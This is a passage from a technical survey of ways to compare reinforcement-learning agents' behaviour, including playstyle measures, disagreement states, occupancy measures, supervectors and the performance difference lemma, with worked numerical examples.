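2. The evaluator finds the states that occur in both players' recordings. States with too few examples from either player can be left out, since their action frequencies would be unreliable.
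3. In each shared state, the evaluator measures the distance between the players' action distributions. Lin and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move from one action to another and how far apart those actions are.
4. The evaluator averages these distances using one player's visits as weights, does the same with the other player's visits, and takes the mean of the two results.

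Suppose that two players share two states, and the distances between their actions are 0.1 in one state and 0.8 in the other. If one player is in the first state for 90% of their shared observations, that player's weighted average distance is 0.17. If the other is in each state half the time, their average is 0.45. The Playstyle Distance is the mean of the two averages, 0.31. If the players share no states, it is undefined.

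To test the measure, Lin and colleagues took a new recording and checked whether the closest of several labelled recordings came from the same player. In the racing game TORCS, rule-based programs drove in 25 styles, combining five speeds with five levels of random noise. The measure identified the right style about 70% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Comparing raw screens did no better than chance, because no two recordings shared a state. In seven Atari games, with 20 agents trained by reinforcement learning in each, accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%. It was 93% or higher for six human drivers in another racing game, but the researchers had asked each driver to keep to a consistent style, so people playing naturally would probably be harder to tell apart.

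Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, made three changes. They used several levels of detail at once, from a single state that includes every screen to a very fine division. They also converted each distance d into a similarity e^(−d), after rescaling the distances so that their average was 1. This makes the measure more sensitive to differences between players who are already close. Finally, they counted states that only one player visited as completely dissimilar. The resulting *Playstyle Similarity* is

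(sum of e^(−d) over shared states) / (number of states that either player visited).

If two players share three of ten states, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their Playstyle Similarity is 2.1/10 = 0.21. Averaging over only the shared states would give 0.7.

Lin and colleagues report that these changes give accuracy above 90% across the two racing games and seven Atari games. This took fewer than 512 observation-action pairs, which is less than half an episode in any of the games.

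The 2024 experiments also show how much the shared states add to accuracy. When every screen counts as the same state, the method compares only overall action frequencies. The next table shows the accuracy of the original Playstyle Distance on 1,024 pairs, with this single state and with three levels of detail combined.

| Game | Styles | Action frequencies alone | Three levels of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
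| TORCS | 25 | 35.1% | 77.5% |
| Human racing game | 24 | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Asterix | 20 | 25.2% | 100% |
| Pong | 20 | 49.9% | 92.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, counting actions was enough. In Asterix, the agents used similar actions overall but in different situations.

Half an episode is enough to identify players in some video games, but not in general. In the number puzzle 2048, tiles appear at random, so two recordings may share few boards even if the players have the same style. The original measure identified ten saved versions of a reinforcement-learning agent in 2048 with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for Playstyle Similarity. Identifying players in Go took far more data. With 200 human players, no version of the measure exceeded 3% accuracy from a single game per player, but the best reached 97% with 100 games each.

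*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the central idea, defining style as how agents choose among the available options in similar situations. It argues that comparing actions without a shared context is arbitrary.

### When action distance misleads

Even when two policies act differently in the same state, their behaviour may not differ. Kanervisto and colleagues demonstrated this on 5×5 grids with pairs of fixed policies. For each pair, they summed the absolute differences in action probabilities over all open cells, then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and compared how often the two policies visited each cell.

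One demonstration compared two policies in an increasingly random environment. The policies chose different moves, but as the randomness grew, both agents ended up wandering in much the same way, so the distance between the states they visited fell. The action distance stayed the same because it does not account for how a move affects the environment.

Another grid had a doorway where a single action determined whether the agent crossed to the other side. Two agents had almost identical policies, so the action distance between them was small, but one never got through. The measure adds 2 for each cell where two deterministic policies differ, whether the cell is a doorway or a dead end. Kanervisto and colleagues compare the doorway to critical points in grasping an object or pressing a button in a video game.

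The last grid contained cells that neither agent could reach. The policies matched in every reachable cell and differed in the others, so the agents behaved identically even though the action distance was large.

Weighting by visits, as the chain rule does, gives unreachable cells no weight. Under heavy randomness, however, it still counts differences in chosen moves, even though those moves hardly affect where the agents go. Playstyle Distance also leaves out unreachable cells, but it ignores everything beyond the doorway because only one agent goes there. Playstyle Similarity counts the cells beyond the doorway as states that the agents don't share.

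Action distance can still be useful for training. Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents on a grid where one direction gave a reward and the others either did nothing or ended the episode. They limited how much the policy could change in each update. A limit on the largest total variation distance worked best, even though they had designed the grid to resemble the doorway problem. Limits based on visited states did worse, but still better than no limit. They also required new episodes to see which states the changed policy visited, whereas action probabilities were available immediately.

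### Looking at disagreements

Another approach is to find the states where two agents choose different actions and see what happens next. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) calls these states *disagreement states*. For two deterministic policies, they are the states where π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s).

Large environments have too many states to check one by one, so Amitai and Amir's algorithm finds disagreements while an agent is running. One agent, the leader, plays the episode. In each state, the algorithm also checks which action the other agent would choose. If the two actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records the states it reaches. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the environment they reach.

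Many disagreements hardly matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how different their results are. It uses the agents' *Q-values*, which are their estimates of the return from taking an action in a state and then following their policy. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's Q-values to a range from 0 to 1 and define the value V(s) of a state as the sum of the agents' highest Q-values there. A disagreement's importance is then

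|V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|.

It is high when both agents consider one of the last states good and the other bad.

Amitai and Amir used the most important disagreements between agents to make short videos of reinforcement-learning agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The three agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. The videos were tested in a study with 74 people. For each pair of agents, those who saw the disagreements were significantly better at picking the stronger agent than those who saw separate videos of each agent's important moments. The separate videos could mislead viewers, some of whom thought the best agent was indecisive because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

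The evidence was weaker when no agent was better overall. In a second study, 45 people watched cars with different driving priorities and judged which car showed a given trait more strongly. The disagreement videos helped significantly in only one comparison. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that result to the separate videos, which happened to show one of the cars only in the bottom lane.

A disagreement can mean that one agent is less competent or that the agents have different priorities. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate these cases. They attribute a disagreement to preference if it meets three conditions:

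- Both agents are confident in their choices.
- They give the disagreement state similar values.
- After each has followed its own policy for a fixed number of steps, they are about equally satisfied with where they have ended up.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied, the method treats the disagreement as a difference in ability.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a car that had to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. They compared a cautious policy, which merged behind the other vehicle, with policies that received larger or smaller rewards for making progress. With the smallest progress reward for which they report results, the new policy also merged behind, and none of the 1,490 disagreements met the conditions. With the largest, the new policy sped up and merged in front, and 927 of the 2,756 disagreements met them. They also compared each new policy with another trained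 on the same reward and with one trained for only a tenth as long. Neither comparison produced any disagreements that met the conditions.

The total number of disagreements was a poor indicator of whether two policies had different strategies. Two competent policies trained on the same reward disagreed 2,910 times, more often than the cautious policy disagreed with the one that merged in front. The filter removed all 2,910 and kept some of the disagreements between policies with different strategies.

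This is good evidence for the method in one simple environment, but the method relies on the agents' own estimates. An incompetent agent that overestimates its prospects could appear satisfied with a bad result, and its mistake would look like a preference. The confidence measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. It uses the softmax function to turn Q-values into shares that add up to 1. Two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1 give a top share of 0.73, below the threshold of 0.8 that Gajcin and colleagues used. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise that share to more than 0.999 without changing what the agent does.

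## Process signals taken from visited states and whole trajectories

A distance between action probabilities doesn't measure whether different actions lead to different states. Recording the states agents visit captures how the environment responds to their actions, but the evaluator has to run every agent for enough episodes to observe this.

### The occupancy measure

For episodes of H steps, Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How does Your RL Agent Explore?*, write a policy's *occupancy measure*, its rate of visits to each pair of state and action, as

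ν(s, a) = (1/H) Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For tasks with no fixed end, the usual formula replaces 1/H with (1 − γ)γᵗ, which gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.9, the first step gets 10% of the weight and the eleventh gets 3.5%.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a left and a right door, picks one, and spends three steps in the room behind it. Policy A picks left with probability 0.9 and policy B with probability 0.6, and both act the same way inside the rooms. A spends 25% of its time in the hall, 67.5% in the left room and 7.5% in the right room. For B, the shares are 25%, 45% and 30%. The table gives the total variation distances for this layout and for one where both doors open into the same room.

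| Layout | Action probabilities in the hall | Visited states | Visited pairs of state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each door has its own room | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Both doors open into one room | 0.3 | 0 | 0.075 |

In the second layout the choice of door changes nothing, so the distance between visited states falls to 0. The distance between pairs stays above 0 because the pairs include the choice itself. An evaluator who wants to ignore moves that have no effect should therefore count only states. The distance between visited states also depends on how long the effect lasts. If the agent spent 30 steps in its room instead of three, that distance would rise to 0.29 in the first layout.

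*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that the occupancy measure also determines the expected return, for policies with or without memory. For episodes of H steps, this return is H Σ ν(s, a)r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the expected reward for that pair. If each step in the left room gives a reward of 1, A's expected return is 4 × 0.675 = 2.7 and B's is 1.8.

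Total variation distance treats any two different states as equally different, whether they are one cell apart or on opposite sides of the map. Nkhumise and colleagues instead use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move. This distance also limits how much outcomes can differ. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the expected discounted returns of two policies differ by at most L/(1 − γ) times the Wasserstein distance between their occupancy measures.

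Counting visits to each state doesn't work for a robot, because its joint angles almost never repeat exactly. *AutoQD* instead applies a fixed set of randomly chosen cosine functions to every visited state-action pair and takes a discounted average of the results, which gives one list of numbers per policy. The straight-line distance between two policies' lists approximates a distance between their occupancy measures that is 0 only when the measures are identical. The user has to choose how close two pairs must be to count as similar, and a very random environment may require many episodes.

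### What the occupancy measure leaves out

Occupancy adds up visits over time, so it loses their order. Laroche and colleagues show this with an environment that has one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it, like a drinks machine with a "pour" button and a "stop" button. Suppose one agent always pours three times and then stops, while another has no memory and at every step pours with probability 3/4 or stops with probability 1/4. Both average three pours and one stop per episode, so their occupancy measures are the same. But the first agent always takes four steps, while the second takes exactly four in about 11% of episodes and stops immediately in a quarter of them.

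If the machine's owner earns a fixed amount per pour, the agents are equally good on average. But if a customer wants exactly three pours, one agent succeeds every time and the other succeeds 11% of the time. This doesn't contradict the result about returns, because that result assumes each reward depends only on the current state and action, while success with this customer depends on the history.

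The example illustrates a general result. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. *AutoQD* treats occupancy as a complete description of behaviour. This is correct for memoryless policies in fully observable environments, at least in the states those policies reach. Language-model agents usually act on a long history, so occupancy is an incomplete description of their behaviour unless the state includes that history.

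Adding a count of past pours to the state would separate the two agents above. For a language-model agent, the evaluator could treat the whole transcript so far as the state. This preserves the full order of events, but two runs soon stop sharing any transcripts, so almost every pair looks as different as possible.

### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues proposed a way to compare visited states when those states are lists of continuous measurements. They borrowed it from speaker recognition, where it turns recordings of different lengths into descriptions of a fixed length. It works as follows:

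1. Run every policy for a number of episodes and pool all the states.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the pool. A mixture describes a cloud of points as a weighted sum of bell-shaped components, each with its own mean, spread and weight.
3. For each policy, divide each of its states among the components according to how well they explain it. This gives the number of states nₖ that belong to component k and their average position Eₖ.
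4. Move the component's mean μₖ part of the way towards that average: μ̂ₖ = αₖEₖ + (1 − αₖ)μₖ, where αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + r).
5. Join the adapted means into one long list, the *policy supervector*.

The constant r, which Kanervisto and colleagues set to 16, keeps a mean near its starting point when the policy has few states there. The distance between policies i and j is

d(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ (μ̂ᵢₖ − μ̂ⱼₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (μ̂ᵢₖ − μ̂ⱼₖ),

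where wₖ is the component's weight and Cₖ its covariance. This is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures.

Suppose a component has mean 0, variance 4 and weight 0.5. One policy has 48 states in it with an average of 2, so α is 48/64 = 0.75 and the mean moves to 1.5. A second policy has 16 states in it with an average of −2, so α is 16/32 = 0.5 and the mean moves to −1. The component adds ½ × 0.5 × 2.5²/4 ≈ 0.39 to the distance between the two policies.

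Because the distance uses only the means, it can miss differences in how much time agents spend in a region. In the layout with two rooms, suppose each room has its own component and both agents stand in the same places within each room. Their adapted means are then equal and their distance is 0, even though A is in the left room far more often. Kanervisto and colleagues mention adapting the weights as well, which would help, but their distance formula requires fixed weights.

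### Tests on five control tasks

Kanervisto and colleagues trained three reinforcement-learning agents on each of several tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to making a simulated two-legged robot walk. They saved 100 versions of each agent during training and measured the distances between the versions.

The true distance between two behaviours is unknown, so they checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in average return. This is a reasonable test on tasks where the reward depends closely on the states, but it uses an outcome signal to judge a process signal. A perfect correlation would be a bad result, because a useful description should also separate agents that get the same return in different ways. They also checked how much the distances changed when they used fewer episodes or drew a new sample.

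Two simpler methods produced distances that correlated with differences in return. One fitted a single Gaussian to each policy's states, and the other trained a neural network to distinguish those states from other policies' states. Both needed many episodes before their distances stabilized. Supervectors with 64 components gave more stable distances from fewer episodes.

An even simpler method divided each measurement into ten bins and used total variation distance to compare the share of time spent in each combination of bins. The results were stable and seemed to capture the behaviour, but the walking robot has 24 measurements, which makes 10²⁴ combinations, and the computer ran out of memory. The main reason to use supervectors is therefore that they scale to larger problems. Even then, mixtures with one to four components were the most stable in some environments.

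Two training trials also favoured simpler signals. In one, an agent had to move up a plane past a wall, which meant first going sideways and slightly backwards. An agent stuck behind the wall scored 0.65, and the best possible score was 3.7. Kanervisto and colleagues used *novelty search*, which rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. Agents got past the wall whether this difference was measured with supervectors or with a single Gaussian. Using the agent's final position scored slightly better than either, but not significantly. Final position suits this task because moving away from earlier end points is often progress.

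The other was the earlier trial of *trust regions*, or limits on policy updates, in which limits based on action probabilities worked best. Of the two limits based on states, agents using the single Gaussian improved slowly but ended higher than those using supervectors, which learned quickly and then got worse.

### Following an agent through training

Supervectors are more useful for studying training from the outside. Kanervisto and colleagues compared roughly 30,000 saved policies and plotted them as points on a map. PPO, a training method that keeps each update small, left long trails of neighbouring points on the harder tasks, while A2C, which has no such limit, left scattered points. Evolutionary methods, which try many random changes, covered a wider area than either. When the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert, the distance to the expert tended to fall as the return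 rose, with an average correlation of −0.47.

Nkhumise and colleagues quantify such paths using occupancy measures. Their *effort of sequential learning* is the total distance a policy travels during training divided by the direct distance from the initial policy to the optimal one. Their *optimal movement ratio* is the share of that travel that brings the policy closer to the optimum. If a policy moves 2 units towards the optimum, 1 unit back and then 2 units forward to reach it, the effort is 5/3 ≈ 1.7 and the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8. A curve of average returns might not show the backward step if the policies before and after it had the same average return.

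### Behavioural embeddings

An analyst often cares about one aspect of behaviour, such as how far a robot drifts to the left. In Pacchiano and colleagues' method, the analyst chooses a function Φ that summarises each trajectory and a second function that gives the difference between two summaries. A policy's *behavioural embedding* is the distribution of summaries over its episodes. The distance between two policies is the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings, computed with the second function.

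KL divergence is poorly suited to this purpose. It requires the probability of each summary under both policies, which is hard to calculate because many unknown trajectories can lead to the same summary. It also doesn't use the analyst's cost function, so it can't reflect that stopping 1 metre from the goal is more like stopping 2 metres away than 50 metres away.

The summary can be a process quantity, such as the list of actions or the number of visits to each state, or an outcome quantity, such as the total reward. Of the two breakfast robots from earlier, one always scores 85, and the other scores 100 on 85% of mornings and 0 on the rest. If the summary is total reward, the distance between them is 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 85 = 25.5, although their mean returns are equal. If the summary is the robot's final position in the kitchen, the distance may well be 0.

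The analyst's choice of summary can also reverse a comparison. On the small grid, with total reward as the summary, the agent that goes north first is at distance 0 from the one that goes east first and at distance 2 from the zigzag agent. With visits to each cell as the summary and the sum of absolute differences as the cost, the distances are 6 and 2. The method doesn't determine which summary represents the behaviour, so the analyst has to choose based on the purpose of the comparison.

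Pacchiano and colleagues made both kinds of choice in their experiments. In two tasks, a wall stood between the agent and its goal, so heading straight for the goal earned reward at first but then left the agent blocked. They rewarded agents for behaving differently from earlier versions. For a point moving on a plane, the summary of behavior was the final state. For a four-legged robot, it was the reward still to come at each step, so "behaving differently" meant collecting rewards in a different pattern. Their method was the only one they compared that reached the goal in both tasks, with five training runs for each. This shows that the summaries were useful for exploration, but not that they describe the robot's behavior well.

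### Learning a description from trajectories

A *trajectory encoder* is a neural network that compresses a whole trajectory into a list of numbers, usually by learning to reconstruct the trajectory from that list. The analyst does not have to choose a summary, and the list can preserve some of the order of events. Kanervisto and colleagues tried an encoder on their control tasks, but it performed poorly, and they suspected that predicting future states was too difficult. The encoder experiments on the walking robot took four days.

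Encoders have worked better in a strategy game. Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025), in *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, recorded 13 existing programs playing against each other, without training any of them. Their encoder turned each stretch of 32 recorded steps into a list of numbers, and they grouped the opening stretches with a standard clustering method. The table shows how well 13 clusters matched the programs' names, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The last row uses 18 hand-made statistics about actions, mostly frequencies, instead of an encoder.

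| Information used | Average over 11 maps used in training | New map |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.618 | 0.585 |
| Actions | 0.660 | 0.668 |
| States and actions | 0.652 | 0.715 |
| Hand-made action statistics | 0.597 | 0.620 |

States did worse than actions here, although one might expect the opposite from the grid examples. Yu Xia and colleagues suggest this is because the state shows both players' units, with a single feature marking who owns each one, while the actions belong to only one player. The hand-made statistics did nearly as well, and the ranking of the encoders is uncertain because there was only one new map.

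A program's name is also an imperfect label for its style. One program, MixedBot, sometimes hands control to another, Tiamat, and the clustering sensibly merged the two. More surprisingly, one cluster contained games by the strong program mayari alongside games by programs that move at random. The recordings showed mayari's workers blocking each other's path and moving back and forth. A win rate would probably hide this fault, since mayari recovered later in the game. Another small cluster contained programs that had lost to an early attack before they could show any style, so the outcome of those games had affected the description of the process.

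### Cutting trajectories into behaviours

One episode may contain several behaviours, and a single list of numbers for the whole episode would blend them together. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides recordings into shorter pieces without using rewards. A neural network takes states and actions as input, assigns each step one of a limited number of codes, and learns to predict the next states from these codes. The method then links the codes in a graph and divides the graph into clusters, based on how often one code follows another and how far apart the codes are.

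The recordings came from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents in three environments. The method found 10 clusters for a running robot, 12 for a grid with lava and 10 for the submarine game Seaquest. Rishav and colleagues gave the clusters names such as "crossing lava", "filling oxygen" and "agent killed". "Agent killed" is an outcome, so leaving out rewards didn't keep outcomes out of the description.

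The cluster names make the behaviours seem more clearly defined than the evidence shows. Three of the ten Seaquest clusters share the name "exploration variety", and Rishav and colleagues admit that some clusters are hard to interpret by eye. They tuned the weight on the distance between codes separately for each environment to get clusters that people could understand. Their printed formula adds the squared distance to the strength of a link, which would link dissimilar codes more strongly, contrary to their stated aim.

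### How many kinds of failure?

Clustering can also sort an agent's failures, so that a developer can look at a few typical cases instead of thousands. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five control tasks. They trained a second agent on recordings of the first and searched for starting positions from which the second earned a higher return. They counted any such difference as a failure, so these failures are missed opportunities for a higher return, and many may be small.

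They compared the first agent's trajectories from these positions using *dynamic time warping*, which lines up two sequences by letting one step match several steps in the other and adds up the remaining differences. It can compare episodes of different lengths, but it can also hide wasted time. If an agent on the small grid bumps into a wall once and stays in place, its sequence of cells has one repeat. The warping distance between this sequence and the same path without the bump is 0, although the returns are 5 and 6.

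He and colleagues then merged the closest trajectories into clusters, step by step, up to a distance threshold. The threshold is a fraction of the distance at which all the trajectories would merge into one cluster. The table shows the average number of clusters over five runs.

| | CartPole | MountainCar | Acrobot | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions found | 105.6 | 3,752.0 | 5,450.0 | 1,738.8 | 1,543.2 |
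| Clusters at threshold 0.10 | 100.2 | 4.2 | 279.0 | 1,029.8 | 1,505.6 |
| Clusters at threshold 0.20 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 130.6 | 93.8 | 1,111.2 |
| Clusters at threshold 0.30 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 445.2 |

The number of patterns is stable, at three or four, only in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, it ranges from 4 to 100. For the walking robot Walker2D, almost every trajectory is its own cluster at the lowest threshold, so the clustering hardly simplifies anything. A statement that an agent has "57 kinds of failure" means little unless the distance measure and threshold are also given.

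### Recorded runs of language-model agents

The same trade-off between order and simplicity arises with language-model agents, whose steps consist of text. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) converts each step into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. One version takes the mean and standard deviation of these numbers over all steps. This loses the order of the steps, so it also includes the numbers for the first, middle and last steps to recover some of it. Another version keeps the full sequence.

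*Divergent Paths* (2026) groups similar steps from up to 50 runs of a task into numbered states, so that each run becomes a path through those states. For one medical benchmark, it drops the final step of every run because the agent's closing diagnosis reveals the graded answer. If that step were kept, the description of the process would include the outcome, and using it to predict the outcome would be partly circular.

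Other methods also record the outcome, but keep it separate from the description of behaviour. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) turns robot recordings into a graph whose paths lead from a start node through clusters of similar behaviour to a node for success or failure. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorts 126 combinations of language model and software framework into five types by how their runs typically unfold, and separately labels each run by whether it solved its task.

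### Milestones

A *milestone* is an event that an expert considers important, such as picking up an object or reaching a room. Milestones give less detail than a full trajectory but more than a final result. Acharya and colleagues label each step with the agent's "strategy", meaning the next milestone it reached, and label success or failure separately.

If the milestones on the small grid are the north-west corner, the south-east corner and the goal, the agent that goes north first and the zigzag agent have the same sequence of strategies, because both head for the north-west corner and then for the goal. The agent that goes east first has a different sequence, though all three agents have the same outcome label. Unlike occupancy, the sequence keeps the order of the events that the expert selected, but it leaves out the zigzag agent's detour because no milestone marks it.

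Acharya and colleagues used seven strategy labels for their grid with fuel pods and an adversary. Four referred to fuel pods, such as the one closest to the agent or the one furthest from the adversary. The other three (reaching the goal, being caught and running out of time) are also ways for an episode to end.

Their agent planned each move with a learned model of the environment, so they could also label episodes the model simulated. On real episodes, decision trees trained on simulated data were only 1 point less accurate for outcomes and 3 points less accurate for strategies than trees trained on real data. The gap for strategies widened to 6 points when every strategy counted equally, so simulated episodes were a poorer substitute for rare strategies than for common ones.

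The labels record in hindsight what the agent reached, not what it was heading for. If an agent is one move from a fuel pod when the adversary catches it, every step of its approach gets the label "agent caught".

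## How far the steps determine the outcome

Two agents in the same environment that choose nearly the same actions in every situation must get nearly the same results. How close the results must be depends on the number of steps and on how much each step can change the result. A lemma from reinforcement learning theory makes this precise, and it also explains why agents with equal results may still act very differently.

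### The performance difference lemma

Take two policies, π and π′, and use π′ as the baseline. Let V′(s) be the baseline's expected return from state s onwards, and let Q′(s, a) be its expected return if it takes action a there first. The *advantage* of that action is

A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s),

which is how much better or worse the action is than the baseline's average choice in that state. Write J(π) for the expected return of π over a whole episode. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the *performance difference lemma* for discounted rewards. For episodes of limited length without discounting, it becomes

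J(π) − J(π′) = E_π [Σₜ A′(sₜ, aₜ)],

where E_π is the average over episodes run by π. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets this version as an exercise, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves it from any step of the episode onwards.

The proof is short. In an episode run by π, add up rₜ + V′(sₜ₊₁) − V′(sₜ) over all the steps, where rₜ is the reward at step t and V′ is 0 once the episode has ended. Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the total reward minus V′(s₀). On average, this is J(π) − J(π′). Given the state and action at step t, the average of rₜ + V′(sₜ₊₁) is Q′(sₜ, aₜ), so each term of the sum averages A′(sₜ, aₜ). (If the episode has a time limit, the state must include the number of steps left.)

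On the 3×3 grid, the baseline here is the agent that goes north first and returns 6. The zigzag agent returns 4. It turns south at its fourth move, from a cell where the baseline would collect 9 more points. The move loses 1 point and leads to the central cell, from which the baseline would collect 8, so Q′ is 7 and the advantage is −2. All the zigzag agent's other moves have an advantage of 0, so this move accounts for the whole gap between the two returns. The agent that goes east first differs from the baseline at its first two moves, but these also have an advantage of 0 because both routes take four moves.

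The lemma averages the advantages of π′ over the states that π visits, so recordings of the baseline π′ alone may miss the difference between the two policies. Kakade and Langford give the example of a corridor where two of the three actions lead left and only one leads right. With 50 states, an agent that picks actions at random takes more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal at the right-hand end. An agent that always goes right would reach it almost at once, but the random agent's recordings would contain no reward, so any advantage estimated from them would be 0.

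### From action distances to a bound

Suppose that every return is between 0 and 1, as it is for a win flag. In a given state, the average advantage of π's choice is

Σₐ π(a|s)A′(s, a) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)]Q′(s, a),

because the baseline's own average of Q′ is V′. Turning π′ into π in that state means moving probability from some actions to others, and the amount to move is the total variation distance between them. At worst, all of it moves from the best action to the worst. The expected return then falls by that distance times the difference between the highest and lowest Q′, which is what the agent has at stake in that state. With returns between 0 and 1, the stake is at most 1. Adding up the steps gives

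|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ E_π [Σₜ TV(sₜ)],

where TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s. An evaluator who knows the stakes can multiply each distance by its stake and get a tighter bound.

Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives the same bound averaged over episodes run by π′. An evaluator can therefore compute the bound from either agent's visits, and the smaller total gives the tighter bound.

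### The doorway

Kanervisto and colleagues' grid with a doorway showed that policies separated by a small action distance can behave very differently. Such policies can also get very different results. Suppose every episode lasts ten steps and policies A and B are identical at nine of them. At the remaining step there is a doorway, which A goes through with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. An agent wins if it goes through and loses otherwise.

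The total variation distance is 0.8 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere, so its mean over the ten steps is only 0.08, even though A's win rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. The bound adds up the distances instead of averaging them, which gives 0.8, exactly the gap in win rates. The lemma also gives 0.8. With B as the baseline, going through has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and staying has an advantage of −0.1, so A's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8.

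The table compares this pair of agents with three others. All four pairs have a mean action distance of 0.08 and a summed distance of 0.8.

| Where the agents differ | Gap in win rate |
|---|---|
| By 0.8 at a doorway that decides the game | 0.8 |
| By 0.08 at every step, where a single slip loses the game | 0.57 |
| By 0.8 at a doorway that raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.008 |
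| By 0.8 at a choice between two equally good routes | 0 |

In the second row, one agent never slips and the other has an 8% chance of slipping at each step. The summed distance is 0.8 when averaged over the careful agent's visits. If a slip ends the episode, the clumsy agent takes fewer steps, and averaging over its visits gives the exact value, 0.57.

### Longer episodes

A small difference at every step can add up to a large one over a long episode. If two agents differ by 0.01 at each step, the bound on the difference between their win rates is 0.1 for 10 steps and 1 for 100. Win rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for longer episodes.

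*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound on the gap in expected return between two policies. Both policies choose an action in every state that one of them visits, and the gap is at most the probability that their choices differ at least once, multiplied by the range of possible returns. The bound therefore never exceeds that range. If an agent departs from a deterministic expert 1% of the time at each step, the probability of at least one difference is 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and almost 100% over 1,000. The measure works best when at least one policy is deterministic, because two copies of an agent that flips a coin at every step would almost certainly differ somewhere, although their policies are identical.

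How close the actual gap comes to the bound depends on whether agents can recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it stays on a ledge and has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step. If a fall ends its earnings, it loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If it can climb straight back and loses only 1 point per slip, the average losses are 0.1 and 0.2 points. Foster and colleagues call the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, if the expert takes over afterwards, the *recoverability parameter*. By the lemma, the gap is at most this loss times the average number of wrong actions. A customer service agent can search again after looking up the wrong order, but it may not be able to undo a refund to the wrong customer.

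Longer episodes did not widen the gap between imitator and expert in Foster and colleagues' main experiments. They trained policies to imitate reinforcement-learning experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, varying the episode length and rescaling the rewards so that results could be compared across lengths. The gap was about the same at every length for the robot and shrank slightly as episodes got longer for BeamRider. Their theoretical explanation is that an imitator that uses the same parameters at every step can have a whole-episode error that depends on how many episodes it learned from and not on their length. Its error per step then falls as episodes get longer, whereas in the ledge example the error per step was fixed.

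### Equal results from different steps

If the summed action distance between two agents is small, the gap in their results must also be small, but the converse is not true. On the small grid, the agent that goes north first and the agent that goes east first both win every time, but one observed move is enough to tell them apart. Their action distance summed over a whole episode is 2, which is large enough that the bound allows any gap in win rate, but the actual gap is 0.

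By the lemma, two agents can get equal results either because every difference in their actions has an advantage of 0, as on the grid, or because the advantages cancel. If a chess program's openings raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points and its endgames lower it by 10, it will have the same win rate as a program that is average at both. A final score is therefore not enough to judge the quality of the steps.

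### Why a summary separates agents less well

A win flag or a return is a function of the trajectory, provided that the trajectory includes everything the score depends on. The *data-processing inequality* then applies: a quantity computed from the trajectory can't separate two agents better than the trajectory itself. For total variation distance, the reason is simple. An observer who has the trajectory can always compute the outcome and guess from that. For KL divergence, it follows from splitting the total into two parts:

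KL(trajectories) = KL(outcomes) + average KL(trajectories that share an outcome).

The last term is never negative. It measures how differently the agents win and how differently they lose, which an outcome signal leaves out.

Suppose one agent wins 50% of its games and another wins 55%. The KL divergence between their outcomes is about 0.005 *nats* (the unit when using natural logarithms) per episode. Suppose each episode also contains 20 choices between left and right, and one agent goes left 50% of the time while the other does so 60% of the time. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per choice, which by the chain rule totals 0.4 nats per episode, or 80 times the divergence between outcomes. An observer who knows both policies and starts at even odds would need about 600 outcomes on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 on the correct agent, but only about eight trajectories.

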